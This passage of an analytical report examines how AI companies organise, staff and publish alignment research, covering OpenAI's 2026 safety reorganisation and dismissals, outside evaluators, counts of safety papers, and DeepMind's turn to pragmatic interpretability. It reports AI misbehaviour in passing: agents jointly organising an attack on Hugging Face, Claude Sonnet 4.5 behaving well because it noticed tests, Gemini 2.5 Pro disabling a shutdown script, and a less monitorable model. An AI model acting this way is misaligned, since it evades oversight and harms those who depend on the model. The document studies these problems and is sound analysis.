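The most important change of 2026 attracted less attention because no team closed. In July Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety teams since 2024, left, and Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

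Chen's reason was that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's history gives his argument some support, since its researchers working on sycophancy-related problems had no part in the decision to release the flattering GPT-4o.

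The teams kept their staff and their work, and may have gained influence. But they lost their separate reporting line to the top of the company, so a safety finding that would delay a model now goes first to an executive who is also responsible for research. Glaese's views on safety therefore matter a good deal, as will her successor's.

After the merger, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its weaker monitorability, but weeks later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. So a negative verdict from the safety teams can still stop a launch, at least when customers would notice the fault.

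### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning readable. Whether the three mishandled secrets is still disputed, and the two sides disagree about what the charge was.

According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, security staff called the three into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI was looking for the source of an article about Astra's design. Investigators said they suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR study the Hugging Face attack, and asked to see the researchers' messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

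Each of them reports a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the alleged problem was that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on model designs with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and he had removed the company's secrets first. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

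On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

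The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Pavel Izmailov, from the same team, reportedly lost his job over similar allegations.

Two explanations fit this pattern. OpenAI may be punishing dissent while giving other reasons. Or alignment researchers may break confidentiality rules more often than other staff because much of their work benefits from talking to people at other companies, which product engineers seldom need to do. In the second case, safety researchers could lose their jobs more often even if everyone acted in good faith. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni's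 work included coordinating with other companies on monitoring, which was bound to conflict with OpenAI's secrecy at some point.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), although Korbak had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. But the access is narrower than the "employee-level" access Altman had promised in September, as Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

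David Robinson's resignation, also in early October, involved no accusation of misconduct. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, which put him close to the release process, and he explained his decision in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushes from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

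Robinson mostly criticized OpenAI's method. He argued that the company fixes problems as they appear, whereas nuclear engineers and the aviation industry build in redundancy so that no single failure causes a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) adds that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. If he is right, working close to product decisions gives safety staff less influence than Chen hopes.

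### Other companies

Anthropic has had resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. A leader's departure is weak evidence about the team, and safeguards research is largely about misuse rather than alignment.

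Anthropic's alignment research has grown in scope since Leike arrived. In January 2024 the company set up a small group under Evan Hubinger to look for ways its alignment methods could fail. Such a group is the closest thing these companies have to an independent internal check. Hubinger was still at Anthropic in September 2026, when he said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His statement put no trade secrets at risk, so his case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat an employee in Balesni's position.

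In October Anthropic also agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures. The excluded categories would have included the subject that got the OpenAI researchers into trouble.

Google DeepMind was consolidating and expanding its safety teams in 2024 while OpenAI's safety team was breaking up. In February, DeepMind brought its existing safety groups and some new ones together in a single AI safety and alignment organisation. In August, leaders of its team for the safety of very advanced AI wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. A few hires can produce a large percentage in a small team, and the leaders had an interest in recruiting. DeepMind's safety researchers work inside its research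 organisation too, so the growth brought no obvious gain in independence.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members moved to the group that built its generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI. The team, which dated from 2019, worked on problems such as bias, so this was another case of a team being absorbed, but it wasn't the closure of an alignment team. At xAI, a former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a dead organisation. This followed a scandal about sexualised images made with the company's chatbot. One anonymous remark isn't enough to establish what alignment research xAI did before or after.

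Here is how the documented cases divide between the end of a team, the end of its work and the loss of its independence:

| Unit | Purpose | Did the team end? | Did the work end? | Did it lose independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | Controlling systems much more intelligent than people | Yes, May 2024 | Partly; some moved to Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for very capable AI | Yes, October 2024 | Partly; the economists continued | Yes |
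| OpenAI Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Yes, early 2026 | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Measuring catastrophic risks | Disputed | No | Probably |
| OpenAI safety teams as a whole | Making models safe to release | No | No | Partly, July 2026 |
| Meta Responsible AI | Problems such as bias | Yes, November 2023 | Not according to Meta | Yes |

Superalignment is the only clear case of a company closing an alignment team. More often, a team's staff and duties continued under managers with other goals.

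### Embedded or separate

A separate team can study problems that no release depends on and give opinions its colleagues don't want to hear, but it may also have no effect on what the company does. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders, but the company didn't give it the computing power it had publicly promised. The older corporate labs had the same weakness when their parent companies didn't use their inventions.

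Researchers who work beside the people training a model learn about faults early, when they are easier to fix. They can also get their methods into the product without persuading another department. For the faults that delay releases, such as agents that exceed their instructions, embedding safety researchers this way is probably the better arrangement. Robinson's experience isn't evidence against this, since he objected to the culture of the whole company, which a separate team would also have faced.

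Embedding works much less well when the right decision is to stop. An embedded researcher's manager usually has a launch date to meet, and the researcher may depend on that manager for promotion and computing time, so the researcher may not object even if nobody forbids it. The Hugging Face attack shows a different weakness. Several people at OpenAI saw parts of what the agents were doing, but nobody with the power to stop the evaluation put those parts together. OpenAI's safety teams had only just moved under research when the attack happened, so the merger can hardly have caused that failure, but it isn't clear that splitting risks among specialists would fix it.

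Companies could embed most of their researchers and keep a small group outside the release schedule that can see everything and delay a launch. No frontier company is publicly known to have a group with both powers. Outside assessors are a partial substitute because they don't depend on the company for promotion and can embarrass it with a critical report. OpenAI's agreements give them access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would notice if models did this. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable.

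The assessors still know less than a well-placed employee, and none of them can delay a launch. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of the NPR report. That makes it hard for the employee to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

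### What so few cases can prove

OpenAI also closes teams that have nothing to do with safety. In November 2026 it dismantled its robotics team and divided the staff between research and applied groups. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* cites a Fortune report that Altman had told employees to abandon "side quests" while the company reallocated computing power, raised money and prepared to sell shares. This makes hostility to safety a less likely explanation for the earlier closures of safety teams. It makes the explanation from lab history, that companies short of a resource fold separate units into their main business, somewhat more likely. OpenAI had wound down robotics once before, in 2020, and rebuilt it in 2024, so these decisions aren't always final.

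There are too few alignment teams to estimate a reliable closure rate. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind each kept an alignment team from July 2023 to December 2026, those teams and Superalignment, which lasted ten months, add up to about 7.9 team-years with one closure, or one closure every eight years. If closures happen at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one every 300 years to one every 1.4 years. Xerox owned PARC for about 53 years, and an average team life of 53 years fits the data at least as well as an average of two years.

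Even that calculation is generous, because the cases aren't independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and when Superalignment closed, some of its researchers strengthened the Anthropic team counted as a survivor. Journalists also cover OpenAI more closely than its rivals, so a quiet reorganisation at Google or Meta is easier to miss. And most of the earlier corporate laboratories had existed for decades when their parents closed or sold them. An observer of Bell Labs in 1928, three years after its founding, would have learned nothing useful about how it would end.

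## What alignment teams work on and what they publish

GE's organisation chart did not show its laboratory's drift toward product needs. For alignment teams too, research papers are a better place to look for drift than reporting lines, and there are far more papers than teams. But papers make it hard to separate the first prediction from lab history, that work drifts to product needs, from the fourth, that companies publish less, because outsiders see the same thing whether a company stops doing long-term research or only stops publishing it.

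### What the companies' safety papers are about

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They put each paper into the category that fitted best, then judged whether reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the products would give companies more reason to do each kind of work in future.

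| Research area | Papers | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness (acceptable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some growth |
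| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little growth |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little growth |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some growth |

The largest category mixes near-term and long-term work, from the training on human feedback that every chatbot needs to ideas such as debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the techniques that would pay off soonest, but about a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, which customers don't ask for. They suggest that this may be due to Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers by the count in their text (their table has 19).

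Two years later, the forecasts have a mixed record. Work on control has grown as forecast, and OpenAI's monitoring of its agents is an example. The forecasts were too pessimistic about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, though they allowed for that exception. Anthropic deliberately trained a faulty model to explain its own security incidents.

The most striking gap is in research on interactions between AI systems, which had no papers. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, since OpenAI's agents organised it together. Delaney and colleagues had thought companies had little reason to study such risks because it is hard to assign blame when several developers' systems interact, but all the agents in this attack belonged to one company. The count of zero overstates the neglect, since DeepMind had published related work that fell outside the criteria and OpenAI may have had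 unpublished work.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives a later and larger count. Ilan Strauss and three colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They found that the companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of university papers.

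Strauss and colleagues counted only six company papers on behavioural problems such as sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking, after dividing credit for papers among their co-authors. They probably missed some because they searched titles and abstracts for keywords. Still, their sample ends one month before OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users.

This seems at first to contradict the prediction of drift, since a research group that served its company's products would surely study how those products fail in use. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company gains little by publicising the damage its products do. They also blame a philosophy among safety researchers that puts future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Delaney and colleagues worried about nearly the opposite, that companies would neglect speculative long-term research.

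Both can be right if companies concentrate on the work in between, getting the next model to behave well before its release. The funding condition also favors this work, because results come soon, the company is almost certain to use them, and the research is less likely than a study of injured customers to end up in court.

But the shift extended beyond companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks safety papers across the whole field. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 percent of those papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 percent to 60 percent. The 2020 baseline is shaky because its percentages are consistent with a total of only 34 papers. Even so, an alignment team that replaced theory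 with tests of chatbots in those years was following a field-wide trend that included researchers with no products to sell.

The companies' choices probably influenced the rest of the field, so the field is not a fully independent standard of comparison. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

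A third count, from a personal blog, is weak evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title alone. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the reverse of what one would expect from their missions. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen simply because its product teams started to post more.

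### Safety research that measures capability

All these counts rely on each paper's own description of its subject. If a "safety" method mainly makes a model more capable, a team can drift into product work while its papers are still counted as safety research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. They took 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test so that it had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they looked for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a measure of general capability:

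capability of model i = w₁ × z_i1 + w₂ × z_i2 + … + w₁₂ × z_i12

Here z_i1 is model i's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. Ren and colleagues then scored the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and safety scores. It is 100 percent if the models rank in the same order on both and −100 percent if the order is reversed.

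| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
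| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A company could therefore raise its scores on the first four benchmarks by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety. The last two rows are more worrying. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a company couldn't expect that problem to go away as its models improved.

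A high correlation doesn't prove that capability alone raised the safety score, because developers of large models may also spend more on making them behave well. GPQA is also a slightly unfair target, since supervision experiments test how much a method helps a weaker supervisor, and a model's raw score is a poor measure of that. Ren and colleagues would answer that the existing evaluations don't separate the two.

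The models are also old, with Llama 3 among the strongest, so the exact figures are out of date. The general point has held up better. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, more likely to respect restrictions and harder to monitor, and no single safety score would have captured all three changes.

The study matters to the prediction of drift mostly as a warning about the 31 papers on human feedback. Most definitions count work on giving people answers they prefer as alignment research, but it is also roughly what a product manager would ask for.

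### A change of direction at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has explained publicly why it moved away from basic questions. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out from the numbers inside a model how it reaches its answers. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this goal in favour of problems it could make measurable progress on. Neel Nanda, a team member and one of the field's founding figures, now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

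The team attributed the change to rapid progress in AI and to the field's mixed record, and thought the strongest argument for the new approach was its likely impact. One of its case studies concerns sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a concept a person can recognise, such as deception. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on the method and judged its progress by how closely the features reproduced the original activity for a given number of active features.

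The features reproduced the activity more closely over time, but nobody knew what the remaining error meant in practice. The method's results on actual tasks were often disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Results on removing knowledge from a model were also poor. The features were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it knows facts about a given person or thing.

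Meanwhile, a simpler technique had worked on an important problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become good at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the pattern of internal activity that went with this awareness and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite the effort researchers had put into them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to explain the change.

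The team now starts from a goal that would help people prepare for very advanced AI and picks a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first, aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and drops it if not.

In one early result, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, which required no interpretability tools, and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

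That shortcut works less well on models that write down less of their reasoning, such as Astra, and a company may then wish someone had continued with the expensive methods.

### Drift or good judgement

A two-week deadline is a very small T. Seen from outside, the team did what the funding condition predicts, while its company was reorganising other research in the same direction. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times report that most of the original AlphaFold authors, whose papers were on predicting the shapes of proteins, had been reassigned within a year.

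Some of the team's reasons are still scientific, and other researchers can check them. The team tried the ambitious approach for a long time, published its disappointments and named the predictions that failed. It also distinguishes its work from applied interpretability, which starts from tasks in current products, such as monitoring for misuse. GE's researchers changed their projects because the business units controlled the money. Nothing in the DeepMind post suggests that anyone at Google forced the team to change direction, although a team would be unlikely to publish that.

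Critics object to the method itself. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical use of a theory before inventing it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability requires extra resources and has to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. The research that survives this competition may not be the research that produced understanding.

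The DeepMind team concedes part of this. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, and the team thinks some of the field should continue undirected research. It argues only that too many researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher should choose something more practical.

That advice is sensible for one researcher or one team. But if every company follows it, each will rely on others to do the basic research, much like the companies Arora and colleagues studied, which gained when their rivals published and they didn't.

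Lindsey's group at Anthropic works differently. By the DeepMind team's account, it follows its curiosity about a strange behaviour until it understands it, and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The case for pragmatism relies on that group's Sonnet 4.5 result. In July 2026 Anthropic also published a paper on a "global workspace" in language models. The term comes from a psychological theory in which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic probably wouldn't delay a release to answer such a question. One paper doesn't show outsiders how much of this work Anthropic funds, but it is at least evidence that the company hasn't stopped.

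The source of the DeepMind team's tasks would be the clearest way to tell drift from judgement. If in two years most of them come from the release tests for Gemini, Google's main AI model, the team will have drifted, whatever its reasons were in 2025. According to the post, a complex method that verifiably works would be welcome, so the team should return to ambitious reverse-engineering if it begins to beat simple techniques. A team that had drifted would probably no longer have the people or the permission to do so. It would also help to know if the team drops projects that would embarrass Google.

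For now, good judgement is a better explanation than drift, because the evidence against sparse autoencoders was real and the team had good reason to want them to work. But drift would have had much the same effect on the research. Fewer people at Google now work on questions that could take ten years, and if the judgement is wrong, there may be nobody at the company able to notice.

### What companies stopped publishing

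The evidence that companies publish less is strongest for work that makes models more capable. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish (as cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

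Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reposts part of the original report, quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google's research helped a competitor at Google's expense, much as Xerox's did after Xerox showed Apple its graphical interface.

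Publication counts suggest the same, with some caveats. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that papers on generative AI declined across the board between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They link this to competition and to DeepMind's new role developing Gemini. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts the industry-funded share at more than 11 percent in 2020 and reports a 14 percent decline since, which would leave it near 9.5 percent.

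A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because universities may have published more. Large companies also depend less on conferences than they used to, since people read and cite what the companies post themselves.

None of these figures isolates alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic each had only about 60 generative AI papers in Strauss and colleagues' data after the adjustment for co-authors, or roughly a dozen a year, so a change from one year to the next means little. The fourth prediction therefore fits capability research at Google but is unproven for alignment research anywhere. The closest thing to contrary evidence is an anecdotal remark in the blog post that counted papers, that safety researchers at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

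### System cards and incident reports

Part of the decline in papers may be a change of format. Companies now put many safety findings in system cards, the documents they release with new models, and Strauss and colleagues did not count these. The card for GPT-6 Astra described experiments on monitorability that could have been published as a paper or two. Incident reports, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic published in the summer of 2026, are an even newer format.

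The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives some idea of how this looks to outsiders. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic (B+), OpenAI (B−) and Google DeepMind (B−) did best on information sharing. The industry did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful systems, and the same three companies got D+, D+ and D. The companies are evidently better at sharing information about their safety work than at producing a convincing plan. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its reviewers probably weren't lenient about existential safety.

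Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is less favourable even on disclosure. It found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency about the most general models declined in 2025 after improving in 2024.

A system card also can't do everything a paper does. The company chooses the tests, publishes the card on launch day, and doesn't need an outside reviewer's approval. Outsiders often can't repeat the experiments because they don't have earlier versions of the model or the tools for reading its internal activity. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have access to records of how people use the products, internal reports of failures that never became public, and fine-tuning data.

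### Why safety results get out

A company may lose little by publishing a method that only prevents harm, even if rivals copy it. Delaney and colleagues give reasons why it might want to publish. A reputation for safety helps attract customers and staff, and good interpretability work impresses the technical people a company hopes to hire. Evaluations can help persuade regulators, and a company that develops its own may influence the tests that everyone later has to pass.

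These incentives also predict which safety results will stay private. Methods that make a model both safer and more useful are commercially valuable, so Delaney and colleagues expected that companies might not publish research on honesty. Companies may also withhold defences against attack and findings that embarrass them. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse, along with work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

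So the published safety papers are a biased sample. They lean towards methods the company loses little by sharing and findings that reflect well on it, which makes the subject counts a poor guide to how alignment teams spend their time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's incident reports are important exceptions.

### Staff and computing power

Budgets would be a much better test than papers, but the companies publish very little about them. No frontier company appears to publish a regular count of its alignment researchers. The available figures, both from 2024, are Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of staff departures at OpenAI and the growth rates that leaders of a DeepMind safety team gave. Those rates imply that the team nearly doubled in under two years, but they don't show how large it was, and both sources were arguing for a position.

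The best number for computing power is still Anthropic's own figure of 6 percent for safety work in a sample week, which no outsider has verified. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented independent estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, divided into research, training and inference. Alignment work falls somewhere within research and training, and there seem to be no independent estimates of its share.

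Paper counts are a poor measure of how much computing a company gives to alignment. Safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers in Strauss and colleagues' data, nearly three times Anthropic's figure for computing. The two numbers cover different companies and years, so the ratio means little, but a gap is to be expected because a safety experiment may need one small model and 30 minutes, whereas a capability experiment can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. A company could halve the computing it gives to alignment and still publish as many alignment papers for a year or so.
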